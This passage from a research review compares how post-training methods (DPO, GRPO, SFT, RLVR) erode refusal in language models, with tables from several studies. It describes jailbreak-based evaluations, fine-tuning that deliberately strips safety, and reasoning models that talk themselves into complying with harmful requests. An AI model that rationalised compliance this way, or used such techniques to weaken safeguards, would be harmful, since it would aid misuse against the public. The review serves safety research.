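In the one seed Lu and colleagues checked, DPO changed both branches by about the same amount, so a smaller change to the safety branch does not seem to explain the result. The average change in the weights was about 0.17% of their original size in both branches, and the two figures agreed to within 0.1%. The internal representations of harmful prompts also drifted by similar amounts, slightly more in the safety branch. A probe based on the refusal direction did not clearly separate the branches.

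The equal weight changes are weaker evidence than they appear. Adam-family optimisers, the usual choice for language models, rescale each weight's step by the recent size of its gradients. With the same learning rate and number of steps, they tend to produce changes of similar total size in any model. If the DPO runs used such an optimiser, the match is little evidence of what training did to refusal. The measure also doesn't capture the direction of the changes. In the geometric theory of Springer and colleagues, two updates of the same length can damage safety by very different amounts if only one points into the few directions that affect it.

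The two branches differed slightly on a measure based on outputs. On held-out UltraFeedback answers, the approximate KL divergence between the SFT and DPO models was 0.0162 in the web branch and 0.0146 in the safety branch, about 10% lower. Shenfeld and colleagues found that this kind of drift on the new task predicts forgetting. The difference in drift may explain part of the result, but 10% is small next to the 25% difference in lost refusal.

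There are no measurements of how far the GRPO branch moved. Lu and colleagues infer from the two branches' equal task accuracy that they must have moved equally. Equal accuracy does not show this, because two models can reach it through different changes to their weights, and only one set of changes may disturb refusal.

Feng, Ghosal and colleagues (2026) offer a possible mechanism in *Early Data Exposure Improves Robustness to Subsequent Fine-Tuning*. They pretrained small models with or without some of the data for the next stage, trained them until they performed almost equally on a skill, and then fine-tuned them on something else. In one experiment, the skill was modelling text about music and the later data was about chemistry. Models pretrained with some of the music data forgot less of it, although they had performed no better before the chemistry fine-tuning.

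The explanation comes from a simplified two-layer linear network, which learns a feature only if the training data make it strong enough. A feature absent when post-training starts stays absent. Without early exposure, the network must therefore learn the new skill by altering features it also uses for other tasks, and later fine-tuning overwrites them. With early exposure, it can build separate features for the skill. The later data do not activate those features, so their gradients are zero and they do not change.

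This could describe the safety branch if its final window created features for recognising harm that SFT then connected to refusal. The order experiment is a problem for this explanation because protection largely disappeared after a later window of DCLM text. Web text should activate those features no more than arithmetic does, so they should have survived. Real models may not separate features as cleanly as the linear network does. Feng and colleagues also used only SFT for the last stage and did not test preference or reinforcement learning.

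### The effect of more pretraining

The early checkpoint made the effect of the final window easy to see, because 500 million tokens were about 1% of all the text the model had been trained on. The effect shrank when Lu and colleagues started from later checkpoints.

| Pretraining before the final window | Window as a share of earlier pretraining | Protection under DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 49 billion tokens | 1.02% | 9.1 points |
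| 504 billion tokens | 0.099% | 3.0 points |
| 4 trillion tokens | 0.0125% | About 0.5 points |

These figures use the full prompt sets, including the BeaverTails prompts that overlap with the safety text, so the first figure is higher than the 8.2 points in the main result. The middle figure has a standard deviation of 4.5 points across seeds, so it can't be distinguished from zero. Shrinking the window at the 49-billion-token checkpoint had a similar effect. A window of 50 million tokens still gave clear protection, but a window of 5 million gave almost none.

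DPO eroded refusal less than half as much in the web branch from the 4-trillion-token checkpoint as in the web branch from the early checkpoint. After DPO, the 4-trillion-token branch refused 99.7% of AdvBench prompts, 70.9% of BeaverTails prompts and 84.7% of XSTest-unsafe prompts, an average of 85.1%. Even if it had refused every prompt after SFT, its average would have fallen by only 14.9 points. The early branch's average fell by 32.8 points on the same full prompt sets.

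Protection may therefore have declined partly because there was little refusal to protect. If the safety text had still prevented a quarter of the loss, protection at 4 trillion tokens could have been at most about 3.7 points. A fall from 3.7 to 0.5 would be much smaller than a fall from 9.1, and it could be noise. The larger concern is that the erosion figures of 17 to 32 points come from unusually undertrained models. Lu and colleagues did not run GRPO from the later checkpoints, so we do not know whether arithmetic training would still erode refusal there.

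### More refusal of harmless requests

The safety branch kept more refusals than the web branch on harmless prompts as well as harmful ones. By keyword count, the gap was 13.5 points on OR-Bench-Hard, whose prompts the model should mostly have answered, compared with 11.3 on OR-Bench-Toxic and 3.1 on AdvBench. Lu and colleagues therefore describe the result as a broad shift in the tendency to refuse. They found at most a weak difference in how harmful the two branches' answers were.

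DPO reduced over-refusal more in the web branch. This difference may also depend on the model, because in Pythia the two branches refused harmless prompts almost equally often after DPO, at 37.8% and 37.7%.

The effect did not extend to other values. The branches' ranking on sycophancy depended on the scoring method, and tests of persona and values showed no consistent pattern.

### Why the figures do not rank the algorithms

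The web branch lost 32.2 points under DPO on UltraFeedback but only 9.1 under DPO on Chatbot Arena. The two GRPO runs fell between these, with losses of 16.9 and 18.2 points, so GRPO removed about half as much refusal as one DPO run and about twice as much as the other. The 23.1-point difference between the DPO runs is larger than the gap between either GRPO run and the UltraFeedback run, so the UltraFeedback result alone doesn't show that DPO is nearly twice as damaging as GRPO.

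Much of that difference may come from the length of training. DPO removed 32.2 points in 469 steps with UltraFeedback (about 0.07 per step) and 9.1 points in 160 steps with Chatbot Arena (about 0.06 per step). We cannot calculate a per-step rate for GRPO because Lu and colleagues do not report its number of steps, nor do they report its learning rate, group size or KL coefficient.

The runs also cannot be matched by how much the models learned, because there is no common scale for comparing learning under DPO and GRPO. The arithmetic runs raised accuracy from near zero to 40% or 59%. After DPO, the two branches ranked 49.3% and 50.0% of held-out preference pairs correctly, no better than guessing. The paper does not define this ranking accuracy, and if it compares the raw probabilities of whole answers, the result could depend mostly on their lengths. The gap between preferred and rejected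 answers widened slightly in both branches.

*Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) compares refusal mechanisms after different kinds of post-training but excludes online preference algorithms for similar reasons. It argues that their repeated cycles of data generation and reward updates would confound a comparison of training objectives.

The share of the loss avoided also doesn't show that GRPO does less damage than DPO to models trained on safety text. The safety branch avoided 64% of the web branch's loss under GRPO on common divisors and 25% under DPO on UltraFeedback, but 58% under DPO in Pythia. Differences between models and tasks are as large as the apparent difference between algorithms.

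### How general the effect is

Lu and colleagues conclude that the effect, meaning the gap between the web and safety branches, is "a property of post-training in general". This also implies that refusal erodes under different algorithms. The experiment supports a more modest version of both claims. DPO and GRPO use different losses, and these runs also differed in data and purpose, yet both eroded refusal in the web branch and eroded it less in the safety branch. That would be an unlikely coincidence if the cause were peculiar to DPO, such as likelihood displacement.

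Two algorithms are too few to support the phrase "in general". The GRPO evidence comes from two arithmetic tasks, one 1-billion-parameter model, and one early checkpoint. Only the web and safety branches went through GRPO, so nobody knows whether the order of the text matters under GRPO or whether educational text would also protect refusal. Lu and colleagues also did not run a second stage of harmless SFT from the same checkpoints, which would have shown whether rewards and preferences matter at all.

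The shared pattern might have little to do with post-training. If the safety branch refuses more firmly to begin with, it would lose less of its refusal under almost any disturbance. A useful control would add random noise to the weights of both SFT checkpoints, equal in size to the changes made by DPO. If the safety branch again kept more of its refusal, the gap would be a property of the checkpoint rather than of post-training.

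The results best fit the broadest of the three hypotheses, that any sustained update without safety data can erode refusal. They are evidence against strong versions of the offline and content hypotheses, since GRPO eroded refusal using newly sampled answers and a reward for correct arithmetic, which does not favour compliance. Weaker versions of both remain possible, because the larger loss under UltraFeedback could come from offline data, a preference for helpful answers, or more training. Running DPO on arithmetic pairs and GRPO with a helpfulness reward would help separate these explanations, but the experiments included neither.

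The GRPO comparison appears to have no published replication or reply. Independent evidence supports parts of the result. Ai2, which develops the OLMo models, reports that preference training made one of them more likely to comply with harmful requests. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) found that models pretrained on positive text about AI remained better aligned than others after identical SFT and DPO. That supports a lasting influence of pretraining, but the study compared endpoints and did not measure erosion. The DPO data also included about 26,000 safety examples, so DPO was partly safety training.

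*Beyond Safe Data* (2026) taught models to reflect on the safety of their answers, some only in post-training and others in pretraining as well. Fine-tuning attacks quickly erased this behaviour in the models that had learned it only in post-training. Harmless fine-tuning left both groups robust, whereas the harmless DPO and GRPO stages here did not. The agent experiment in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* is another case in which later training did not erode safety.

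Manifund's *Exploring the benefits of alignment pretraining*, a funding proposal, describes a larger planned test. The plan is to pretrain a model with the architecture of SmolLM3-3B on 500 billion tokens and introduce alignment training at five points. Each version would then go through SFT, DPO and GRPO in sequence, to test whether early alignment training protects a larger model through a full pipeline. Because GRPO would follow DPO, the experiment would not compare the two algorithms from the same SFT checkpoint.

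## Experiments that vary the fine-tuning objective

Lu and colleagues' DPO and GRPO runs differed in data and task as well as algorithm. Other experiments come closer to changing only the training objective, either in the original safety training or in the later fine-tuning that weakens its effect. In these experiments, the differences between objectives are mostly small or inconsistent, and other choices, such as the data or the number of trainable weights, often matter more. None of them measures refusal after both DPO and GRPO.

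### Six objectives for the same tasks

Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026), in *Objective Matters*, fine-tuned released chat models on harmless tasks with SFT, DPO and four other objectives. Odds ratio preference optimisation (ORPO) adds a preference term to SFT, and KL-regularised fine-tuning adds a penalty for drifting from the original model. Conditional fine-tuning puts a control token, such as a marker for safe behaviour, before each prompt in both training and use. Inoculation prompting adds an explicit request for bad behaviour to half of the training prompts, so that the model links such behaviour to the request and avoids it elsewhere.

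The tasks were school mathematics (GSM8K), engineering questions (SuperGPQA), legal reasoning and cybersecurity advice. Every run used LoRA, the same learning rate and a fixed number of training tokens. The study did not test reinforcement learning, so it can provide evidence about DPO but not GRPO.

The safety evaluation used harmful prompts from StrongREJECT inside five jailbreaks, including a role-play and a translation into Zulu, and a classifier judged the answers. All six versions of a model start from the same checkpoint, so the difference in attack success rate (ASR) between any two after training equals the difference in how much their ASR changed.

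Vennemeyer and colleagues conclude that the choice of objective matters only in longer runs. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens, the ASR was similar for all six objectives. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, it had risen most steeply under SFT and DPO and was lowest under ORPO. After 800,000 tokens of GSM8K, the ASR was 8.7% for ORPO and 9.3% for inoculation prompting. They report a similar pattern in five Gemma, Llama and Qwen models, although at 400,000 tokens the results were only beginning to group by objective instead of by model.

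Their averages for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct support this conclusion less well. The table shows the mean ASR across all jailbreaks and token budgets, with 95% margins for GSM8K. The margins for the other tasks are between 1.7 and 1.9 points.

| Objective | GSM8K | SuperGPQA | Legal | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 8.5% ± 1.2 | 11.9% | 12.3% | 12.4% |
| DPO | 9.1% ± 1.3 | 10.9% | 12.3% | 11.6% |
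| ORPO | 6.8% ± 1.0 | 11.5% | 11.9% | 11.5% |
| KL-regularised | 11.5% ± 1.6 | 11.0% | 12.0% | 11.7% |
| Conditional | 9.5% ± 1.4 | 10.8% | 12.3% | 11.8% |
| Inoculation | 10.1% ± 1.4 | 12.4% | 11.8% | 11.2% |

On the three tasks other than GSM8K, all the intervals overlap, and the largest gap between any two objectives is 1.6 points. DPO averages 11.0% across the four tasks and SFT 11.3%, so these figures provide no evidence that DPO is more damaging than SFT.

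The gaps are larger on GSM8K, but not all are in the expected direction. KL-regularised tuning has the highest ASR, although the authors describe it as slowing the rise. Its interval overlaps with DPO's and lies just above SFT's. Averaging over budgets could hide a gap that appears only at the larger ones. With six budgets, for example, a 6-point gap at only the two largest would average 2 points. But this can't explain the KL result. If the KL runs started level with SFT and their ASR then rose more slowly, their average would be lower than SFT's, but it is 3 points higher.

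The choice of jailbreaks may explain part of the conflict. The paper's main curve of ASR against token budget uses a single jailbreak, in which the model plays a character with no restrictions, while the table averages over all five. The objectives could produce different ASRs under that jailbreak but not under the others.

The ORPO model had a low ASR on GSM8K, but it also learned less. After 800,000 tokens, it solved 60.0% of the problems, compared with 73.5% for inoculation prompting. Some of its apparent safety may reflect a smaller change to the model. Comparing the methods at equal accuracy would be fairer than at equal token counts.

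### Hidden differences between the objectives

The six objectives used the same prompts and correct answers, but their training data differed in other ways. Vennemeyer and colleagues included unsafe answers among the rejected ones for DPO, and ORPO also learned from pairs of safe and unsafe answers. SFT had no such examples. The DPO and ORPO runs were therefore partly safety training, and ORPO's advantage on GSM8K could come from the data rather than the objective. DPO on ordinary arithmetic pairs might have raised the ASR more than these runs did.

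The DPO formula in the paper also omits the reference policy. It defines the gap between the two answers as:

Δ = log π(y⁺|x) − log π(y⁻|x)

In standard DPO, Δ is zero for every pair at the start, so every pair gets the same initial push. Without the reference policy, the push depends on what the model already prefers. Suppose a safe model gives an unsafe answer a log probability 50 lower than the correct answer. With β at 0.1, βΔ starts at 5, and the initial push is only about 1/75 of the standard one. A model that was already safe would then learn very little from the unsafe examples. The formula may be shorthand, since the paper cites the standard method, but the two versions could affect safety differently.

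The KL runs are also hard to interpret. The penalty's coefficient was 0.001, so 10 nats of drift would change the loss by only 0.01. With so weak a penalty, one might expect the KL runs to behave almost like SFT. The 3-point gap on GSM8K between the KL and SFT runs would then roughly indicate how much two similar runs can differ by chance. The printed formula also subtracts the penalty from a loss that training minimises, which would reward drift, but this is probably a misprint.

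One result counts against that reading. On a questionnaire about narcissistic, Machiavellian and psychopathic traits, the SFT models drifted clearly at 400,000 to 800,000 tokens, while the KL and ORPO models did not. The penalty may therefore have limited changes in persona without making jailbreaks any less effective. If so, persona tests would be a poor guide to jailbreak resistance, and vice versa.

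### Safety that survived helpfulness training

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* reports a counterexample to the idea that later DPO generally undoes safety. It used four released models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and ToolEmu, a set of 144 simulated tool-use tasks. Judge models scored each attempt at a task from 0 to 3 for safety and, separately, for helpfulness. The models were trained with DPO first on pairs that favoured the safer attempt, then on pairs that favoured the more helpful one. The table averages the published scores over models and judges, with β at 0.05.

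| Training | Safety | Helpfulness |
|---|---|---|
| None (released model) | 1.35 | 2.22 |
| Helpfulness DPO only | 1.48 | 2.21 |
| Safety DPO only | 2.39 | 1.48 |
| Safety DPO, then helpfulness DPO | 2.24 | 1.62 |

The paper measures persistence relative to a model that had only helpfulness training:

persistence = (safety after both stages − safety after helpfulness DPO only) ÷ (safety after safety DPO only − safety after helpfulness DPO only)

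With the averages in the table, this is (2.24 − 1.48) ÷ (2.39 − 1.48) = 0.84. The paper also reports an average of 84%, for both β = 0.05 and β = 0.1. Individual models ranged from 64% to 105%, where a figure above 100% means safety improved during the helpfulness stage.

Another explanation is that the helpfulness training was simply ineffective. The author is sceptical of this but has not ruled it out, and the scores give it some support. Helpfulness DPO did not make the released models more helpful, and after safety DPO it recovered less than a fifth of the helpfulness lost in the safety stage. Because the training had so little effect on helpfulness, the experiment is a weak test of whether safety can survive helpfulness training.

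The trade-off between the two scores strengthens this concern. Across all training configurations, larger gains in safety went with larger losses in helpfulness (linear fit, R² = 0.77). In the table, safety DPO gained about 1.4 points of safety for each point of helpfulness lost, and the later helpfulness stage lost about 1.1 points of safety for each point of helpfulness gained. At those rates, restoring all the lost helpfulness would have lowered safety by 0.8 to 1.0 points, most of the original gain. This rough extrapolation suggests that safety persisted largely because helpfulness did not recover.

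Some models in the training data, such as GPT-5.1, scored well on both measures, so the trade-off was avoidable. DPO on pairs chosen for their combined score still produced models near the same line, but those runs used only about 2,100 or 3,600 pairs, compared with at least 10,000 for the others.

Reversing the order of the stages gave a very different result. When safety DPO came last, only 11% of the helpfulness advantage survived at β = 0.05 and 4% at β = 0.1. The algorithm was the same, the datasets were similar in size, and the reference policy was always the model at the start of the current stage. The responses favoured in the preference pairs must therefore explain much of the difference in how far each stage overwrote the previous one. This is good evidence that the content of the preference data matters, although safety here mostly means careful tool use rather than refusal.

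### Refusal taught by DPO is also fragile

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead varied the safety training algorithm and kept the later fine-tuning fixed. They gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct extra safety training by SFT or DPO, then fine-tuned all its weights by SFT on harmless Alpaca examples and measured ASR on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests.

| Extra safety training | ASR before Alpaca | After 100 examples | After 5,000 examples |
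|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2% | 75.4% | 71.2% |
| SFT on 256 safety examples | 0% | 85.7% | 74.8% |
| SFT on about 10,000 safety examples | 0% | 59.6% | 67.6% |
| DPO on safety pairs | 0% | 67.0% | 67.9% |

DPO provided no special protection. After fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, the DPO model's result fell between those of the two SFT versions, which used different amounts of safety data. Guo and colleagues conclude that the fragility does not depend on the alignment algorithm.

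The starting model limits that conclusion because Meta had already trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to refuse, and its ASR was only 6.2% before any extra training. DPO removed those last 6 points, so most of the refusal that later collapsed came from Meta's post-training. The experiment shows that adding a DPO stage does not make existing refusal durable, but it does not compare a model that learned to refuse from DPO with one that learned from SFT.

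The results also show that a 0% ASR is a poor measure of how firmly a model refuses. The model with 256 extra safety examples started at 0% but ended with a higher ASR than the model with no extra training. As with Lu and colleagues' branches, models that look almost equally safe in a standard test can respond differently to the same update.

Five passes over 100 examples in batches of 20 make only 25 weight updates, but the learning rate was high, at 50 times the one used for safety DPO. The fine-tuning damaged more than refusal. In the model with no extra safety training, accuracy on the MMLU knowledge test fell from 68.6% to 55.0% after 100 examples and to 28.0%, close to chance, after 5,000.

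After LoRA training on 100 examples, the same model had an ASR of 2.4% and an MMLU score of 68.2%. Its ASR was 73 points lower than with full fine-tuning, whereas the DPO model and the model trained on 10,000 SFT examples differed by 7 points. The ASR rose to 44.8% when LoRA training used 5,000 examples.

Guo and colleagues also tested whether the damage came from particular Alpaca examples. They ranked the examples by how strongly their gradients conflicted with safety and trained on the 100 with the least conflict. For the model with 256 extra safety examples, this lowered the ASR from 83.0% with random examples to 54.2%. Under another ranking method, the low-conflict examples did more damage than random ones to the model with 10,000 safety examples. The content of the data affected how much safety the model lost, but an update this large caused serious damage in every case, and every low-conflict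 run ended with an ASR above 52%.

Refusal was easy to restore. Ten safety examples brought the ASR back to 0% after training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 50 did so after training on 5,000. In the model with 10,000 extra safety examples, copying in the final layer's activations from before the Alpaca training restored 96.9% of the lost preference for refusal over compliance. The model apparently still detected harmful requests, but detection no longer led to refusal. It is unknown whether the same is true after DPO or GRPO on harmless data, because the later update here was always SFT.

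### Safer at the start, but no better at keeping it

Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, also taught safety by SFT or DPO and then fine-tuned on Alpaca, this time with 10,000 examples. A judge model scored the harmfulness of answers to AdvBench prompts from 1 to 5, and the harmful rate is the share scoring at least 3. In the rows below, the SFT runs used answers from released chat models as safety examples, and the DPO runs used existing preference pairs.

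| Safety training | Starting model | Harmful rate after safety training | Harmful rate after Alpaca | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Qwen2.5-7B | 46.5% | 63.8% | 17.3 points |
| SFT | Mistral-7B | 18.3% | 73.2% | 54.9 points |
| SFT | Llama-3-8B | 37.7% | 68.7% | 31.0 points |
| DPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | 0.1% | 75.4% | 75.3 points |
| DPO | Alpaca-7B | 66.3% | 86.8% | 20.5 points |
| DPO | Vicuna-7B | 7.6% | 48.5% | 41.0 points |

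The authors conclude that DPO makes models safer than SFT does at first, but that the models still lose much of that safety. The first claim holds for two of the three DPO models. The exception, Alpaca-7B, gave harmful answers to two-thirds of the prompts even after safety DPO. On average, the DPO models began about 10 points safer than the SFT models, but after further training the averages were nearly equal, at 70.2% for DPO and 68.6% for SFT.

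Differences in starting model and training data confound the comparison. SFT started from base models and DPO from models that already followed instructions. The SFT runs mixed 1,000 harmful prompts with 9,000 harmless ones, whereas the DPO runs used 10,000 prompts from a dataset of safety preferences. In the two Mistral runs, which are the closest match, DPO began 18 points safer than SFT and finished 2 points less safe. Given the confounds, this is weak evidence that DPO made safety more fragile.

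The study was mainly about the wording of the safety examples. Zhang and colleagues argue that models easily forget fixed refusals because these refusals are unlike the models' normal language. They propose instead using answers that explain why the particular request is harmful. With SFT, models trained on these answers ended with harmful rates 16 to 19 points lower than models trained on fixed refusals.

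Much of that gap existed before the Alpaca stage. The protection figures in the table separate better retention from a safer start. A positive figure means that the harmful rate rose less with the proposed method than with the baseline, which is fixed refusals for SFT and the existing pairs for DPO.

| Safety training | Starting model | Advantage before Alpaca | Advantage after Alpaca | Protection |
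|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Qwen2.5-7B | 20.4 points | 16.1 points | −4.3 points |
| SFT | Mistral-7B | 13.3 points | 16.4 points | 3.1 points |
| SFT | Llama-3-8B | 6.8 points | 19.2 points | 12.4 points |
| DPO | Mistral-7B-Instruct | −0.1 points | 4.1 points | 4.3 points |
| DPO | Alpaca-7B | 8.3 points | 2.4 points | −5.8 points |
| DPO | Vicuna-7B | 4.0 points | 2.7 points | −1.3 points |

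The natural answers clearly helped the Llama model keep its safety, but their protective effect was small or negative in the other five cases. The method is still useful because every model ended up safer, but the evidence that it makes safety more durable is much weaker.

The DPO rows also compare two sources of offline data. The proposed method chose both answers in each pair from 50 that the starting model had written, while Alpaca-7B wrote the answers in the existing pairs. Teaching safety with the model's own answers made little difference to how much safety remained after later fine-tuning. The result does not show whether the source of the answers would matter if DPO were the later stage.

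### Using the algorithms to repair safety

In *The Art of (Mis)alignment*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) deliberately removed safety from four released models and then tried to restore it. They compared four SFT methods with DPO and ORPO. ORPO removed safety most effectively and DPO restored it most effectively, although DPO also made the models less useful.

ORPO had the lowest ASR in Vennemeyer and colleagues' GSM8K runs, the opposite of its position here. The likely reason is that the GSM8K runs used ORPO to reward correct answers over unsafe ones, while this study used it as an attacker would. An objective that strongly reinforces its preferred answers can help or harm safety, depending on what those answers are. DPO and GRPO can also remove refusal when someone deliberately uses them to train a model to stop refusing.

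DPO's success at repair seems to conflict with the result for Manacá, the Brazilian-Portuguese model that refused none of 16 harmful prompts after safety DPO. The models may have differed in how likely they still were to refuse before DPO. With β at 0.1, a margin of 1 means that training has multiplied the odds of a refusal against a harmful answer by about 22,000. If those odds started at 1 to 10,000, the refusal becomes about twice as likely as the harmful answer, but if they started at 1 to a billion, it still has a probability of only about 0.00002. A released model that has recently stopped refusing may be closer to the first case, which would fit Guo and colleagues' finding that ten safety examples can restore refusal.

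GRPO has a different problem as a remedy, because it needs the model to produce some good answers of its own. *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably* (2026) takes this into account by running its reinforcement-learning methods both with and without an initial epoch of SFT. The experiment uses a model that shows a known bad behaviour in response to a cue, and tries to suppress it with SFT, GRPO and other methods on the same 1,000 cued prompts. SFT, GRPO and one other method use the same number of optimiser steps.

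The initial epoch of SFT could matter more than the number of GRPO steps. If the model almost always shows the bad behaviour, most groups give GRPO no signal until SFT has made good answers more common. The model could therefore learn very different amounts from two GRPO runs with the same number of steps.

So an algorithm's failure to restore refusal is not evidence that it leaves refusal intact. GRPO may fail to repair a model that never gives a safe answer and still disturb refusal when it trains a model on arithmetic, as it did in Lu and colleagues' experiment.

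### What comes bundled with the algorithm

Adding a GRPO arm to these designs would not alone isolate the algorithm's effect, because the usual recipes differ in other ways. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026), which applies SFT, DPO and GRPO in sequence, is an example. Its DPO stages use the model at the start of the stage as the reference policy. Its GRPO stages set the KL coefficient to zero, on the grounds that the original base model would be an unsuitable reference for a model that has already been through SFT or DPO.

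That is a reasonable choice for training, but it leaves GRPO without the reference model that DPO has. If the two stages changed a model by different amounts, this difference could be the cause. GRPO could use the model at the start of its own stage as the reference, as DPO does. Its KL penalty would still work differently from DPO's reference term, but both algorithms would measure drift from the same point.

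The existing experiments support fairly well the conclusion that teaching safety with DPO does not protect it from later SFT. They provide much less evidence about which algorithm does more damage when used in the later stage. Vennemeyer and colleagues found little average difference between DPO and SFT, but their DPO data included safety examples. The agent experiment used DPO in both stages, and the outcome depended heavily on which behaviour was preferred in the training pairs. Neither result shows that DPO is especially harmful to refusal, and neither experiment tested whether GRPO would do less harm with the same data.

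## Reinforcement learning on mathematics, code and agent tasks

In Lu and colleagues' experiment, GRPO on arithmetic lowered refusal in one small model by 17 to 18 points, but Cho and colleagues concluded that RLVR on mathematics and code preserves safety. The studies' measurements conflict less than their conclusions. The average safety improvement in Cho and colleagues' study comes entirely from two runs on a pretrained mathematics model, which had not been trained to refuse. In their three runs on chat models, harmful answers became slightly more common. The two studies also differ in at least six ways that could affect refusal, and of these only the starting checkpoint has been tested under GRPO in a controlled experiment.

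### Six runs behind one average

Cho and colleagues compared eight fine-tuned Qwen models with the models they started from. Six were trained with RLVR and two with SFT. Each model answered 1,418 harmful prompts: 1,000 from BeaverTails, and the rest from four smaller sets about hate speech, controversial topics, physical safety and general harm. One classifier labelled each answer as harmful or not, and another scored it from 0 (safest) to 4.

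The share of harmful answers fell by an average of 3.2 percentage points after RLVR (95% interval 2.3 to 4.1) and rose by an average of 24.75 points after SFT (95% interval 22.7 to 26.7). The average harmfulness score fell by 0.02 after RLVR and rose by 0.83 after SFT.

The RLVR average combines very different runs. For each run, the table pools the five prompt sets and weights every prompt equally, which reproduces both published averages to within 0.1 points. Changes are calculated from unrounded rates.

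| Starting model | Later training | Harmful before | Harmful after | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B (pretrained only) | GRPO, mathematics | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (pretrained only) | GRPO, mathematics | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (pretrained only) | REINFORCE++, mathematics | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
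| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO, code | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO, mathematics | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (OpenThinker) | 9.8% | 25.0% | +15.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | SFT (s1.1) | 9.8% | 44.1% | +34.3 |

Harm rose by an average of 2.4 points across the four RLVR runs that did not start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. That model gave harmful answers to 60% of the prompts before RLVR, so its improvement is not evidence that RLVR preserves refusal. The paper's p-values, 0.97 for the score and 1.00 for the rate, come from a one-sided test of whether harm rose on average across all six runs, so a large fall in the mathematics model can hide a small rise in the chat models.

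Only the three Instruct runs start from models that developers had trained to refuse, and their average rise is 2.3 points. If we treat the answers as independent samples, the 95% margins are about 2.7 points for mathematics at 7B, 2.6 for code and 2.4 for mathematics at 32B, so the increase is clear only in the 32B run. In the 7B mathematics run, the harmful rate rose from 14.3% to 17.1% on BeaverTails and from 27% to 34% on physical safety, but both changes are within sampling error. In the 32B run, it rose from 9.9% to 15.7% on BeaverTails, well outside sampling error, and changed by no more than 2.5 points on any other set.

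Small prompt sets can easily miss a change in refusal or suggest one that did not happen. *Phantom Gains* (2026) ran the same refusal test three times on the same checkpoints from a self-training run guided by majority votes among the model's own answers. The measured changes were −1.5, −11.5 and −0.5 points, and the second was statistically significant. The test used 50 requests with four sampled answers each and could reliably detect only changes of about 11 points or more. The physical-safety set in the Qwen experiments has 100 prompts and a margin of about 13 points for a change between two models, so it could not have confirmed a 7-point rise.

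Cho and colleagues also report that the choice of reinforcement-learning algorithm made little difference. They compared GRPO with REINFORCE++, another policy-gradient method, on Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The two trained models had similar harmfulness scores on BeaverTails (2.86 and 2.76), but their harmful rates differed more, at 52.6% and 38.0%. The GRPO model came from a different project, SimpleRL-Zoo, so the runs may have differed in more than the algorithm. The comparison is also of limited use here because neither run started from a model trained to refuse.

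Reinforcement learning on a pretrained model can substantially raise or lower the rate of harmful answers. Latif and colleagues tested versions of Olmo 3 7B that went straight from pretraining to reinforcement learning. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of the prompts in SORRY-Bench. The rate was 35.1% after training on mathematics, 25.7% after code and 10.3% after instruction following, but 55.7% after training on general prompts. These differences suggest that the training task and its reward greatly affect safety, although these runs cannot measure the loss of refusal learned from SFT.

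### What the comparison with SFT can show

The fairest comparison between RLVR and SFT in the Qwen experiments is among the three models that started from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. Harmful answers rose by 4 points in the model trained with GRPO and by 15 and 34 points in the two trained with SFT. This difference is too large to be explained by sampling error, and it fits the earlier evidence that SFT disturbs old behaviour more than online training does.

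The SFT models also improved far more at mathematics, however. Accuracy on MATH500 rose from 81.6% to 93.2% in OpenThinker and 91.6% in s1.1, but only to 82.2% in the GRPO model. On AIME24, a harder competition test, accuracy rose from 13.3% to 60.0% in OpenThinker, 53.3% in s1.1 and 16.7% in the GRPO model. The GRPO gain would be one extra problem out of 30. In the 7B chat model, GRPO on mathematics lowered the MATH500 score from 77.2% to 76.2%.

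The GRPO-trained models kept most of their safety but barely improved at mathematics. They might have lost more safety if training had continued until they matched the SFT models at mathematics. But the amount a model learns is unlikely to fully explain how much safety it loses, because one SFT model, OpenThinker, improved slightly more than the other, s1.1, on both tests and lost less than half as much safety. The two were trained on different reasoning examples, and the content of those examples may explain the difference.

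Cho and colleagues did not test DPO. They argue that verifiable rewards let developers separate capability from safety more easily than DPO does, but they base this on their covariance theorem, which covers only prompts in the training set. Their experiments support the claim that light RLVR training does less damage than extensive SFT.

### Reasoning models that argue themselves into compliance

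Yong and Bach (2025), in *Self-Jailbreaking*, report much larger losses. They tested nine reasoning models on 313 harmful prompts from StrongREJECT, without any jailbreak. The ASR was below 5% for the ordinary models they used for comparison and 60% to 95% for the reasoning models.

The name describes what the models often wrote before complying. For example, when asked how to steal customers' credit card details from a shop, a model might suppose that the user was a security professional testing the shop's defences, although nothing in the prompt suggested it. Others decided that the request was hypothetical, educational or part of a story. These rationalisations appeared in roughly 20% to 60% of the successful cases, so they only partly explain why the models complied.

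At first sight this contradicts the claim that RLVR preserves safety, but most of the models had learned to reason from SFT.

| Model | Starting model | Reasoning training |
|---|---|---|
| s1.1 (7B, 14B and 32B) | Qwen2.5-Instruct | SFT |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled 7B | Qwen | SFT |
| DeepSeek-R1-distilled 8B | Llama 3.1 | SFT |
| Phi-4-mini-reasoning | Phi-4-mini | SFT and reinforcement learning |
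| Nemotron-Research-Reasoning 1.5B | DeepSeek-R1-distilled Qwen | Reinforcement learning |
| UniReason-Qwen3-14B-RL | Qwen3 | Reinforcement learning |
| rStar-Coder-Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3 | Unknown |

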